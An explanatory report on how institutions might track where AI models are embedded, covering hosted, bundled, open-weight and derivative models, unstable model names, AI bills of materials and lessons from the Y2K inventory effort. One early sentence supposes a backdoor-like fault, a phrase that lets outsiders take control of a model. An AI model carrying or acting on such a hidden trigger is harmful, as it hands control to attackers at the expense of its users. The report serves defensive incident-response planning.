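# Can institutions keep track of where AI models are embedded?

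## What it means to know where a model is embedded

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that uses them to turn an input such as a question or an X-ray into an output. Institutions seldom run a model by itself. An embedded model works inside another product, service or workflow, such as an email program or a billing system, and users often don't know which model it is. A deployment is one place where a particular version of a model runs for a particular purpose. A hospital that uses one model both to draft letters and to sort appointment requests therefore has two deployments.

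Suppose researchers find a serious fault in a model, such as a phrase that lets outsiders take control of it, or a tendency to write insecure code that its developer never noticed. Every institution that uses the model then has to work out where it runs, who owns each use, and whether anyone can stop it. The natural place to look is the institution's inventory, which lists the systems or models it uses, with an owner, purpose and location for each. Institutions did a similar search before the year 2000, when they looked for date faults in their computers. Software companies have since developed machine-readable lists of a program's components, which should make the next search shorter.

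The size of a search for an AI model would depend on how widely AI is used, and survey estimates of that differ. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that 25.0% of American establishments used AI and another 28.2% expected to start within six months, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In computing and publishing, the share using AI was above 60%. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The gap is probably due in part to the many very small businesses in the Census survey. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the Census figure had reached 40.7% by October, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

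In August 2026, 53% of US employees told the pollster Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*). A few months earlier, one in five did not know whether their organisation had brought in AI tools (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). These surveys do not count deployments, and people can only report the AI they have noticed.

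### The ways in

A programmer can connect a system directly to a model with a few lines of code that send each request over the internet to the provider's computers and receive the answer. This is a hosted model because the weights stay on the provider's computers. The programmer knows about the connection, and the finance department could learn of it from the invoice. The provider can see which account sends the requests but may have to guess what the customer does with the answers.

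A model can also arrive as a feature of something the institution already owns. In September 2025, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, at first only for customers who opted in. It then announced that it would switch them on by default for most commercial customers from 7 January 2026 (McCann, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*). Microsoft notified administrators on 8 December, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025), so a customer that had never chosen Claude had about a month to notice the change. In the EU and the UK, the models depend on an administrator's setting, according to Microsoft's instructions. The supplier and any administrator who reads the notices therefore know about the models, but someone writing a memo in Word very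 likely does not. Audit records may not help much either, because Office 365 for IT Pros complained that they had lacked detail when Copilot's Researcher agent used Anthropic's models.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them outside the developer's control, with no account or invoice. The engineer who downloaded the file knows it is there, and an IT department can find it by searching its own servers, but the developer has no list of the people who hold copies. A model can be both open-weight and hosted, since a cloud company can download open weights and sell access to them over a network. IBM's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* cites an estimate by the researchers Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, account for about 96% of the revenue from running models for customers. Revenue is a poor guide to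 the number of deployments, because a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays no provider for each use.

When a fault turns up in a hosted model, the provider can withdraw the model from every customer at once, whether or not it knows what will break, but a downloaded copy keeps running until whoever has it turns it off.

Some models arrive on ordinary PCs and phones along with other software. According to the computer scientist Alexander Hanff, Google's Chrome browser downloads a file of about 4 GB for Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the user's own machine, without asking first. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its writer found the file, named weights.bin, in a normally hidden folder on a Mac. Google knows what it ships, but an IT department had little reason to look for the file until someone like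 Hanff published its name. A department that knew the name could search every laptop for it.

A derivative model, made from another model by further training, merging, compression or imitation of its outputs, is harder to see. It may inherit the parent model's faults. In March 2026 the company behind the code editor Cursor released Composer 2 as its own model, without announcing that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that this became known only after Kimi employees examined the model, and cites a figure of around 50,000 business customers for Cursor. Even a customer with a scrupulous inventory would have listed Cursor and possibly Composer 2, but not Kimi.

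An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task in many steps using other software, and it may call other models along the way. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that an agent can start up for a single task, act with authority someone delegated to it, and cease to exist when the task is done. An annual survey of departments will not find such an agent, and its only trace will be a log, if its operator kept one.

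Unsanctioned use, or shadow AI, occurs when staff or teams use a model that the institution has neither approved nor recorded. For example, when an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot on a private phone, the employee knows about it, but the provider sees only a private account with no link to an employer, and the employer can't see the use at all.

### Why a model's name is not enough

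Knowing where a model is embedded requires both finding the deployment and establishing what is running there. The model's name is often unreliable evidence of what is running.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek offered its chat model to programmers under the name deepseek-chat. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, that name pointed to eleven successive versions between May 2024 and April 2026. DeepSeek announced each change, but customers' code kept working unchanged, so nothing in their own systems alerted them to it. From September 2024, another name, deepseek-coder, pointed to the same model. When DeepSeek retired its V4 Flash model in September 2026, it redirected requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which had a new architecture. A customer whose inventory listed "deepseek-v4-flash" then had a product running on a different model from the one recorded.

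Google Cloud deliberately offers something similar, with aliases that always point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. Customers do not always know which kind of name they have. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked whether Google had swapped the model, because its answers about short audio clips had become less consistent even though the customer had kept the same settings since April. Less consistent answers are weak evidence of a swap, but the post shows that the customer could not tell from its own side whether it was still using the same model.

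Anthropic handles this more strictly, and promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model ID never change, although its short aliases for some earlier models can change which model they point to. Changes to the software around the model, such as the safety classifiers that screen requests, can still produce small differences in behaviour while the weights stay the same. The same model can also have different IDs on different platforms. Claude Haiku 4.5 has three: claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 from Anthropic, claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google's cloud, and a version with an added prefix and suffix on Amazon's Bedrock service. Someone who searches a company's code for exactly one of these strings will miss the others.

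Some products have no single model to name. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot has an automatic mode that picks a model for each task based on the task's difficulty and which models are available. When GitHub published *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) in June, the candidates included two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and GitHub expected the list to change. Programmers can see which model answered by hovering over the response. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* mentions a 10% discount on model costs for paying customers who use the automatic mode. A correct inventory entry for this product would list the models it might use and be backed by a log of which model produced each response.

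Friedman and Leiserson advise identifying a model by more than its name. They want its version, any registry number, and a cryptographic hash, which is a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. They would also record the models it descends from, and list its supplier separately from the organisation that originally made it. The hash works well for downloaded weights but is much less useful for a hosted model, because the customer never holds the file and has to trust the provider about which model is running. Where a supplier does not know or will not disclose a detail, Friedman and Leiserson recommend recording it as a "known unknown". This is better than a blank, which could mean that nobody asked.

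### Parts lists and where-used records

A bill of materials lists what is in one product. The software version is the SBOM, and the AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models and datasets. A where-used record instead lists every product or site that contains a given component.

Take an imaginary hospital group with four products.

| Product | Owner | Model in its bill of materials |
|---|---|---|
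| Dictation tool, 11 clinics | Medical records | Model A, version 2 |
| Coding assistant | IT department | Model B, version 1 |
| Billing system | Finance | Model A, version 1 |
| Letter drafter | Outpatients | Model C, derived from Model A, version 2 |

On a Friday evening, the developer of Model A announces a dangerous fault in version 2. If the hospital has only the bills of materials, the person on duty must read all four and then find out where the affected products are in use. A where-used record has a single entry for Model A, version 2. It lists the dictation tool at eleven named clinics and, through Model C, the letter drafter, which someone must now test or switch off as a precaution. Billing uses version 1 and can carry on unless the developer finds the fault there too. The record saves little time with four products, but with four thousand from hundreds of suppliers, it could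 give the hospital an answer that night instead of the following month.

In principle, each record is the other one inverted, and a computer can convert between them in seconds. But this works only if the hospital has a bill for every product and every bill identifies Model A in the same way. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's naming habits give some reason to doubt that the identification would be consistent. The hospital must also add information that no supplier's bill contains, because the bill describes the dictation tool as shipped and only the hospital knows about the eleven clinics.

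Suppliers need their own where-used records to tell which of their products, and then which customers, have the faulty part. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contracts or regulation could require a vendor to answer when a customer asks whether a product contains a given component. This answer would be a supplier declaration, a vendor's statement about what its product contains or whether a fault affects it. They do not think this is enough in the long run, because they want customers to already have the information when a threat appears, instead of having to write to each vendor.

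### What a usable inventory has to do

Coverage is the share of real deployments that appear in the inventory. It is the most important test and the hardest to apply, because nobody knows the true total. An institution can estimate coverage by searching again with a different method and comparing the results. If the inventory lists 80 deployments, and a scan of network traffic finds 50, of which 40 were already on the list, then coverage is about 40/50, or 80%, and the true total is about 100. The estimate assumes that the two methods miss things independently, which is often untrue. The scan and the questionnaire used to build the inventory can both miss a model built into a supplier's product, and then the coverage estimate is too high.

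Accuracy is the share of entries that correctly state the model, version, owner and location. A short list of well-checked systems can be very accurate and still have very poor coverage.

Freshness is the delay between a change in the world and the matching change in the record. Between 21 August and 1 December 2025, the name deepseek-chat pointed to four versions in turn. An institution that reviewed its inventory in early September and early December would have recorded the first and last versions and missed the two in between.

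Depth is how far down the chain of suppliers the record goes. For a Cursor customer, the first step leads to Composer 2 and the second to Kimi K2.5. Time to answer is the time from asking "where do we run this?" to having a list that somebody can act on, including the hours spent waiting for vendors to reply.

How much each test matters depends on what the inventory is for. Routine oversight means deciding which uses to approve, checking that each has an owner, and reviewing the riskiest ones more closely. An auditor can work on a yearly cycle, concentrate on important systems and tolerate some errors, because there will be another review. For this purpose, it may be enough to know that the letter drafter uses "a language model from supplier X".

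In an emergency, responders need to know the exact version of the model and every place it is deployed, however trivial, since an attacker can get in through a forgotten test server. They need someone to call at night and a way to stop each use, whether that means cancelling a key, changing a setting or deleting a file from two thousand laptops. They also need to know what happens to patients or customers when it stops. They will want the list to include doubtful cases, because a false alarm takes a phone call to resolve, while a missed deployment leaves the fault running.

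Institutions also need a record of where models were used in the past. An institution that switches off a faulty coding model still has the code the model wrote over the previous six months, and an inventory that lists only the current version of each model will not help anyone find that code.

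## The Y2K search: how institutions located date-sensitive systems

In the late 1990s, institutions around the world had to find every computer and machine that might go wrong when 1999 became 2000. Many found it hard to list what they owned, even though they knew what the fault was and when it would occur. They are likely to know less than that about a fault in an AI model.

### Two digits for a year

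Programmers had long recorded years with two digits to save storage, so 97 stood for 1997. Programs that did this could not tell 2000 from 1900, because both were stored as 00. If a program calculated ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, someone born in 1935 would be listed as 64 in 1999 and minus 35 in 2000.

Some systems went wrong early, probably because they dealt with future dates. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US military, had a program that used dates to select stock items for deletion. It had wrongly selected more than 90,000 items before the Defense Department noticed in 1996, according to *Defense Computers* (1998), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which examined federal agencies for Congress.

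The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007) studies how the US Air Force handled Y2K. Its opening chapter, *Background*, explains that a chip or operating system, which keeps the current time, could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. A database could fail whenever it had to handle a date in a different century. The most difficult faults arose between systems that each worked correctly alone, for example when the owners of one changed its date format and the other misread the new dates.

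Searchers had to list the connections between systems, called interfaces, as well as the systems themselves, because a failure in one system could shut down another. In a military exercise in July 1997, testers set the clocks forward past 1999 and one component of a command system failed. It sent error messages to the main computer, which shut down although it had no date fault of its own.

### Why equipment was harder to search

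An institution that had the source code of its office software could use a scanner to search it for dates. This was not always possible, because many government systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented, and sometimes the source code was missing.

Embedded systems, the chips and software built into equipment such as pumps, lifts and medical devices, were usually harder to check. The manufacturer kept the source code. A machine could count days internally, perhaps to schedule its own maintenance, without displaying a date. The chip often came from a supplier's supplier whose name was not on the case. Two units with the same model number could contain different chips, because manufacturers change parts during a production run. An Air Force software group told the National Research Council that even ordinary PCs bought from the same vendor a few months apart came with different versions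 of the BIOS, the software that starts the computer. When searchers found a date fault wired into a chip, they had to replace the chip because nobody could edit it.

The Defense Department's figures for February 1998 show how far its searchers had got.

| Equipment | Total | Compliant | Not compliant | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 826,762 | 350,694 | 381,882 | 94,186 (11%) |
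| Communications devices | 88,166 | 52,117 | 17,216 | 18,833 (21%) |
| Facility devices, such as lifts, security systems and medical equipment | 100,421 | 27,041 | 14,264 | 59,116 (59%) |

The department had an answer for nearly 90% of PCs but only about 40% of facility devices. GAO did not check these numbers, and the totals are too low because the Air Force and several other parts of the department had not yet identified their equipment.

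### The five phases

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies, divided the work into awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation.

The awareness stage involved persuading senior managers that the problem was real, then appointing a programme manager with an office and a budget. GAO wanted contacts in every business area, because it did not think the computer department could do the job alone.

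The search took place during assessment. GAO told agencies to list their systems across the whole organisation and link each one to the business activity it supported. The list was to show each system's owner, hardware, programming languages, operating system, telecommunications, and internal and external interfaces, and whether its source code and documentation still existed. Agencies were also to look outside the computer department, at building systems and telephone switches. They were then to rank the systems by how much harm a failure would do and when it would probably happen.

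During renovation, programmers converted, replaced or retired each system. They could expand the year to four digits or use windowing, which kept two digits and added a rule for interpreting them, such as reading 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049.

Validation meant testing single programs, then programs working together, and finally whole systems with live data. Experts expected it to take about 45% of the total effort. Testers also needed to know what counted as a pass, but the usual definition, borrowed from federal purchasing rules, was vague. It required a system to process dates accurately in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The Council points out in *Managing ICT Complexity*, the study's second chapter, that this could mean every date from 1901 to 2100, which the common operating systems could not handle because Windows dates began in 1980 and Unix dates ended in January 2038.

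During implementation, institutions put the repaired systems back into service, with contingency plans in case a partner's data arrived in the wrong format or not at all.

GAO wanted agencies to finish renovation by mid-1998. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 main departments and agencies had completed assessment. The other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost.

### Asking the supplier or testing the machine

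For equipment, the search usually began with a walk around the site. Staff wrote down anything that might contain a date, with its maker and model, and asked the supplier whether it would work. They tested it where they could by setting its clock forward. They then decided whether to fix it, replace it or work around the fault, such as by entering dates by hand. At Scott Air Force Base in Illinois, the list included the traffic lights and the railway crossing outside the main gate, where staff had to check that the barriers would still come down.

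Some date faults were not worth fixing. Lockheed Martin found that the operating system in one of its products did not recognise 2000 as a leap year. The only effect was a wrong date stamp on files that one utility program created or changed on 29 February, so the company did not fix the fault.

Supplier declarations took little effort to collect, because one letter could cover every unit of a model. Staff at Scott collected stacks of them, but at the bottom of every one the manufacturer declined to confirm that the product would keep working after the new year. Other vendors would not say yes or no for fear of being sued. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information Disclosure Act, which protected organisations from liability for inaccurate statements made in good faith. The law made it safer to answer, but suppliers still had limited knowledge of how their products would behave.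 One software supplier had tested its product with dates on both sides of 2000 and still warned that it could not fix bugs in the underlying operating system.

Hands-on testing could reveal faults that a supplier had missed or kept quiet about, but it took skilled labour. Code scanners reported thousands of possible faults, which someone then had to check by eye. They also flagged two-digit years that programmers had already made safe by windowing. A central Air Force group scanned software for Air Mobility Command, which runs the service's transport aircraft, and found some real problems. But the command's programmers had to spend time helping the group run the program and explaining which of the other findings were harmless.

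Manufacturers of some medical devices advised hospitals not to test them because of the embedded chips. The Department of Defense (DoD) Inspector General's *Summary of DoD Year 2000 Audit and Inspection Reports II* (1999) reports that DoD medical logistics staff instead joined American Hospital Association working groups that reviewed manufacturers' test results, and that teams visited the manufacturers to see how they had tested. This seems a good compromise, since one visit to a factory could serve every hospital that used the device. Health officials judged that devices still awaiting a fix were safe to use in the meantime, and began work on a waiver process for them.

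Searchers also had to choose between testing one unit of each model and testing every unit. Suppose a hospital has 200 pumps of five models and each test takes an hour. Testing one pump of each model takes five hours, while testing all 200 takes one person five weeks. The shorter method is reliable only if all pumps of the same model have the same chips and software. The hospital could first group the pumps by chip and software version, but it would have to open the cases or rely on the supplier for that information.

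Software had the same problem. The third chapter, *Aligning Organizational and ICT Strategies*, reports that one Air Force software group told the Council its released versions were often not the ones in use, because some bases had never installed them and others had installed them wrongly. Testing a released version therefore revealed little about the software at those bases.

Testing every unit could still miss faults between systems, so the Air Force also ran end-to-end tests, which followed a whole task through all the systems it needed. A support group recalled that just before a test began, with the experts already in the room, someone would discover that a system worked differently than everyone had thought.

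A medical unit at Scott estimated that it spent about 20,000 hours on Y2K and should have needed about 12,000. Its staff complained that they answered to several bosses and had to supply the same data in different formats. A medical division, possibly the same one, attributed about half of its effort to handling guidance from five different units. These figures suggest that reporting on the search could take as much labour as searching, but they cover all the Y2K work, so they do not show how much more labour a test took than a letter.

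### The Pentagon's central list

By March 1999 the Defense Department had counted about 28,000 information systems. About 2,300 were mission-critical, meaning that a military mission depended on them. According to its Inspector General, the department also had hundreds of thousands of pieces of equipment containing tens of millions of chips, some of them date-sensitive. In early 1998, five full-time staff at headquarters oversaw the Y2K effort, and they had no authority to question the figures the services and agencies sent them.

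The department already had a central inventory, a database called DIST. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1997), an earlier audit, examined it. DIST held over 9,000 systems and had room for more than 140 pieces of information about each, but many managers had entered only the minimum, sometimes just a name. When the department analysed 223 entries in February 1997, 55% listed no interfaces, 61% listed no software and 26% named no responsible organisation. Another gap was location: 77% did not show where the system was running, so a commander could not use those entries to find out which bases to call.

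Some entries were out of date. In three business areas, DIST listed 92 old systems as shut down, while the managers responsible said only 43 had been. When the Air Force compared DIST with its own Y2K database, it found over 1,100 systems that appeared only in DIST. The Army found a discrepancy of more than 200. Comparing two lists takes little effort, but it does not show which list is right.

Managers had to ask DIST's administrators to run queries for them. Officials told GAO that they distrusted the data, which gave them less reason to keep it up to date. In February 1998, the department classified the whole database as secret because detailed information about its mission-critical systems had been available on the internet. The concern was reasonable, since a complete list of systems and their locations would be very useful to an attacker, but classification also locked out the people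 who were supposed to update the database.

Defense programmes also disagreed about what counted as one system. The F-16 fighter programme reported 86 systems aboard its aircraft and the F-15 programme reported 32, while the C-17 and B-2 programmes each counted everything on board as one. GAO found in 1997 that the Defense Logistics Agency had left out thousands of programs that its field staff had written. Other parts of the Defense Department were still finding systems late in the search, and the count of non-mission-critical systems rose by more than 3,700 between November 1997 and February 1998.

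The Army had 376 mission-critical systems, and 120 still needed reprogramming, according to Nextgov's *GAO targets Army's Year 2000 effort* (1998). Of its 19,731 other systems, 12,120 still needed work in February 1998. Army units had identified 1,009 interfaces that needed fixes, but GAO found that the Army lacked most of the detailed information it needed to oversee that work. In its 1998 *Defense Computers* report on the Army, GAO asked the Army's chief information officer to make every component correct its inventory by 30 July, 17 months before 2000.

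The Navy relied on DIST instead of keeping its own inventory, so it had to build separate databases once DIST became secret. Route Fifty's *Navy needs cohesive strategy for year 2000 fixes, GAO report says* (1998) reported that the Navy had also left repairs to its commands without first setting up an effective central office. The Navy later increased its coordinating office from 10 people to 16. In February 1999 it told GAO that it had signed agreements covering all its mission-critical interfaces.

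Independent audits were the main check on units' self-reports. Army and Air Force auditors found large discrepancies between the central records and the records kept by the people who ran the systems. Between October 1998 and February 1999, auditors and inspectors issued 43 reports, memos and briefings on the department's Y2K work. Ten found problems with reporting, ten with interfaces and fifteen with testing. When auditors visited two plants that destroyed chemical weapons, none of the systems that monitored the air inside the buildings were compliant. The Army then sped up the repairs.

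Another audit concerned Global Positioning System receivers. Defense units, civilian agencies, contractors and allied countries had bought some of them directly, and the programme office could not complete its list of receivers, partly because many of those buyers did not cooperate. The office was in much the same position as a developer whose open-weight model has spread to people it does not know.

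### Triage and the fixed date

No large institution could check everything thoroughly, so GAO told agencies to start with what they had to do, such as paying disabled veterans, and then identify the systems those tasks depended on. An agency would then check a payment system before one that booked meeting rooms.

The Pentagon let each component rank its own systems. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers, complained that the department could not compare one component's "mission-critical" videoconferencing system with another's logistics system. The board estimated that a proper list of priorities would be at most a tenth as long. In February 1998, 83% of the mission-critical systems under repair were in renovation or validation, compared with about 80% of the others, so the ranking had hardly affected the order of the work.

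Everyone faced the same fixed deadline, which eventually brought money and attention, but slowly. The Defense Department took 16 months to issue its management plan and a year to set up a steering committee, which first met nine months after that. In August 1998 the Secretary of Defense said progress was insufficient and made all senior commanders responsible, along with the computer staff.

By February 1999 the department reported that 72% of its mission-critical systems were compliant, up from 24% a year earlier. Over the same year, the number of systems it called mission-critical fell from 2,915 to 2,306. The 1,670 compliant systems would be 57% of the original total. Some of the systems dropped from the count had probably gone out of service, but relabelling systems as not mission-critical may account for part of the improvement.

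As time ran out, institutions also accepted that they would miss some faults and planned how to keep operating anyway. In early 1997, only two of the 52 steps in GAO's guide concerned contingency plans. A year later, GAO published a whole guide to contingency planning.

### How the Air Force built its inventory

The National Research Council's researchers interviewed staff at Scott and Yokota, an air base in Japan, before and after the new year. They spoke to people at headquarters and the major commands, and held a workshop in April 2000. The interviews explain well why records went wrong, but they can't show how often this happened across the Air Force's 108 bases.

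The first warnings came from programmers working on particular systems, at the Cheyenne Mountain command centre in 1993 and on radar aircraft in 1995. At that time three people were working on the problem for the whole Air Force. One office in Air Mobility Command recalled that there was still no policy in October 1997. In November, units were to report to their host base, and by the following spring, up their own chain of command instead. Some units that had already done the checks had to repeat them in another format.

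The main list was the Air Force All Systems Inventory. Each unit entered its own technology and assessed the risk. Each entry had separate fields for the sponsor, the owner and the programme office. Nobody had defined these terms for a system that one unit had paid for, several used and another maintained, so units decided for themselves. Air Mobility Command argued for months with the centre that developed electronic systems over who owned certain software.

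A system's owner had to do the work, which gave units a reason to say that a system belonged to someone else. The communications squadron at Yokota considered 70% of its systems to be outside local control, so it regarded that share of its assessment as already done. At Scott, a database listed systems that the base used but did not own, but staff did not inventory them. A central owner could list such a system once and still not know all the places that depended on it. The hospital group with eleven clinics would have the same problem if it relied on the supplier to keep the record of its dictation tool.

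The list left out some technology. Units bought equipment with government credit cards and connected it to the network, and a communications officer at Yokota said there was "no central way of knowing what's on the network". Staff had also written programs for their own offices, often with unusual date formats. In one case, the Y2K work reached a small database program just before its author retired.

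People reported systems by nicknames, acronyms, codes or descriptions, so the centre that collected these reports spent as much effort identifying the systems as following up the problems. The inventory software was awkward to use, which led to wrong entries, and some bases lacked the programs that others used to gather data.

By January 1998, auditors had identified 1,600 mission-critical systems in addition to the 550 the Air Force had defined, according to Government Executive's *Air Force Y2K Costs May Rise* (1998). If both used the same definition of mission-critical, the Air Force's list had covered about a quarter of the total, but the gap is so wide that their definitions may well have differed.

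The scope of the search also kept growing. In August 1998 one mobility office received guidance to look at computer equipment, and three months later it had to start opening machines to look for chips. Staff there thought there were a thousand times more infrastructure items, such as traffic lights and alarms, than computer systems. The Air Force added a second database, the Air Force Evaluation Database, and later extended both databases to record how systems worked together on a mission. At the height of the effort, staff in one command updated the inventory weekly, and often daily.

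The Air Force also asked units to sort their systems into four classes, from C1 for the most critical to C4 for the least. The Air Force Communications Agency recalled that everyone called their systems mission-critical at first, dropped the label from many of them when it brought extra deadlines, and restored it when Congress provided money for mission-critical work. Despite the four classes, one command put its most important command system and a training CD for cargo handlers through the same process, and staff there were annoyed at having spent so much time on the classification.

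Keeping track of versions was just as hard. At Scott, the only way to find out whether people were using a software patch was to ask them. The Air Force eventually reduced the problem by stopping most changes. Once a system had passed, any further change before the new year needed a strong justification and several extra layers of approval. One office went from releasing more than one update a week for a critical command system to fewer than one every three or four months. This annoyed the programmers, but it gave the people keeping the inventory far fewer changes to record. A customer using DeepSeek's model in the autumn of 2025 could not stop changes to it in this way.

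## The Y2K outcome: what the search missed and what it cost

Very little broke when 1999 became 2000. In December 1999, the White House budget office reported that 99.9% of mission-critical systems in the 24 main federal departments and agencies were compliant, up from 21% in May 1997. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, GAO's September 2000 review of lessons, describes most of the errors that agencies reported after the date change as minor.

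The failures that did occur help show where the search went wrong. An institution could miss a system, misjudge its risk, certify it while it still had a fault, or add a new fault while repairing it.

### What failed

A bad repair caused the most serious American failure. Just after midnight Greenwich time, on the evening of 31 December in Washington, a ground station lost the ability to process data from some US spy satellites. The Pentagon knew about this system and had already patched it. *Blind Spy* (Randle, 2000), a Voice of America report, explains that experts had tested each part of the patch but never the whole system, because that would have meant shutting down a critical computer. A Pentagon spokesman said the parts "didn't fit together" (Deseret News, *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*). Staff set up a backup in a couple of hours, but it took them more than two days to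 repair the main system. According to CBS News, the backup could process more than half of the incoming data. The Defense Department had run 31 major end-to-end tests before the new year, but evidently not on this system.

On 28 December 1999, card terminals that British shops had installed only that summer began rejecting valid cards. The bank HSBC explained in The Irish Times' *UK retailers hit by Y2K bug while airlines are upbeat* that the terminals compared the current date with a date four working days ahead and read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. About 20,000 terminals had the fault, and shopkeepers had to telephone for authorisation. The Register (1999) reported that the manufacturer, Racal, had an estimated 180,000 terminals in use, but most did not use polling, the regular contact with the bank's computers that set off the fault.

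HSBC could say how many of the faulty terminals it had supplied (14,000), so it had not lost track of them, but someone had misjudged new equipment. The card industry had already searched its terminals for a different date fault. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, a lecture by the former head of Deloitte's international Y2K consultancy, recalls that about 10% of Visa's machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. A terminal could pass a test for that fault and still fail when it had to process a date four days ahead.

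A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) system that warns of sudden wind changes near runways stopped working at eight sites just after midnight Greenwich time. Staff had it running again in about two hours. GAO notes that the failure could have affected flights in severe weather. The FAA had probably wrongly certified the system as compliant, given how few mission-critical systems were still on the non-compliant list in December.

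Medicare's Y2K problem came from computers the government did not own. By mid-February 2000, the contractors that process Medicare claims had received at least 50,475 claims with service dates of 1900 or 2099, from 872 submitters. Most came from healthcare providers that had not upgraded their systems. The agency that ran Medicare had contacted about 1.2 million providers directly, but it could not repair their systems for them. Contractors returned the claims, so the bad dates caused little harm beyond delay.

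The worst documented harm occurred in Sheffield, where a hospital laboratory had wrongly passed a program as ready for 2000. The program, which staff had written 12 years earlier, estimated a pregnant woman's risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, partly from her age and blood tests. From January 2000 it miscalculated women's ages and reported many high-risk pregnancies as low-risk. *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service* (Chozos, 2009), a doctoral thesis, reconstructs what happened from the official inquiry.

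A nurse at another hospital noticed in mid-January that too few high-risk results were coming back. She then found an older woman with a low-risk result, although the woman's age alone should have put her in the high-risk group. When the nurse telephoned the laboratory, a staff member asked the colleague who had tested the program for Y2K. The colleague said the tests had gone properly, and nobody logged the call. A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern in the spring and finally put it in writing. In May, laboratory staff corrected a mother's date of birth and saw that her calculated risk did not change. One of the program's original developers then found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes.

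A member of staff searched the records for about 12 hours to find the affected women and identified roughly 150 wrong results; the final count was 158. Chozos reports that two of the women gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions, while The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports four such births. The inquiry blamed "a degree of overconfidence in the processes used and the software". The Y2K test had made matters worse because staff took it as a reason to dismiss evidence that the program was wrong.

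In all five cases, someone responsible already knew that the system existed. This is only weak evidence that the inventories were complete, since official reports would seldom mention a forgotten machine that printed a wrong date. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), an Australian economist's critique of the whole effort, quotes the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American work. The Council said that over 70% of companies surveyed had Y2K glitches before the new year, and that the public was unaware of almost all of them.

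### Why so few chips failed

Embedded systems had caused the greatest alarm. Thomas cites a British government report that put the number distributed worldwide at about 7 billion in 1996. The report said about 5% failed compliance tests, rising to 15% in manufacturing and to between 50% and 80% for the more sophisticated systems. At 5%, 350 million systems would have had a fault. The New York Review of Books put the number of embedded chips at about 50 billion in 1999, so even the number of things to check was very uncertain.

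The food company Kraft tested 832 of the programmable controllers that ran its factories. Only 83 used dates, and 4% of those had a date problem. That is about three controllers, or 0.4% of the total. The typical rate for manufacturing in the British report was about 40 times as high. Kraft is only one company, but its result suggests that forecasters gave too little weight to how many chips never use a date.

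The Pentagon's early figures look much worse. In February 1998, about a third of the lifts, medical devices and other facility equipment whose status it knew were not compliant. But "not compliant" could mean anything from a wrong date on a printout to a machine that stopped.

*The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) shows how much that distinction matters. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist, sat on Cambridge University's Y2K committee, which asked more than a hundred departments and about thirty colleges to list and check their systems. Most systems were fine, and most of the others needed only someone to reset the date in January. One heart monitor would put the wrong date on its tapes, but its users didn't mind because doctors interpreted the tapes straight away. Manufacturers had supplied patches for all the expensive equipment, such as scanners.

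The university replaced a few systems that nobody could patch, including three intruder alarms and two building access systems. Anderson thought it could have coped without replacing them, since someone can fit an ordinary metal lock to a door in half an hour. He concluded that none of the faults found would have had a serious impact even if the university had ignored them until January. Some returns were flawed. One department asked for a new microwave oven, and another listed two instruments of the same model on one page, one as compliant and the other as awaiting a call from the manufacturer.

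Quiggin also argues that a machine with an internal clock can lose the date whenever its battery runs out, so if it needed the right date to work, it would already have failed many times. This is persuasive for most equipment, but there were exceptions. A Swedish nuclear plant set its computers forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, and the computers shut down the reactor. Chrysler ran the same test at a car factory in 1997, and the security system would not let anyone in or out.

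The forecasts were too high partly because people applied failure rates from complicated equipment to simple chips and treated every date error as a breakdown. Thomas also accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat somewhat to sell their services.

### What it cost

Government figures are the most reliable, although they cover only part of the work. In October 1998, Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funding for federal agencies' Y2K work, on top of what they spent from their ordinary budgets. British departments had to check more than 300,000 critical systems, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000). At the peak of the work, the Ministry of Defence alone had 1,350 staff assigned to it.

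| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency fund for US federal agencies | $3.35 billion | GAO |
| US Defense Department | $3.6 billion | Pentagon, in Randle |
| United States, public and private, 1999 | $34 billion | IDC, in Thomas |
| Italy, public and private, 1999 | $2.5 billion | IDC, in Thomas |
| UK Ministry of Defence | £150 million | UK Government |
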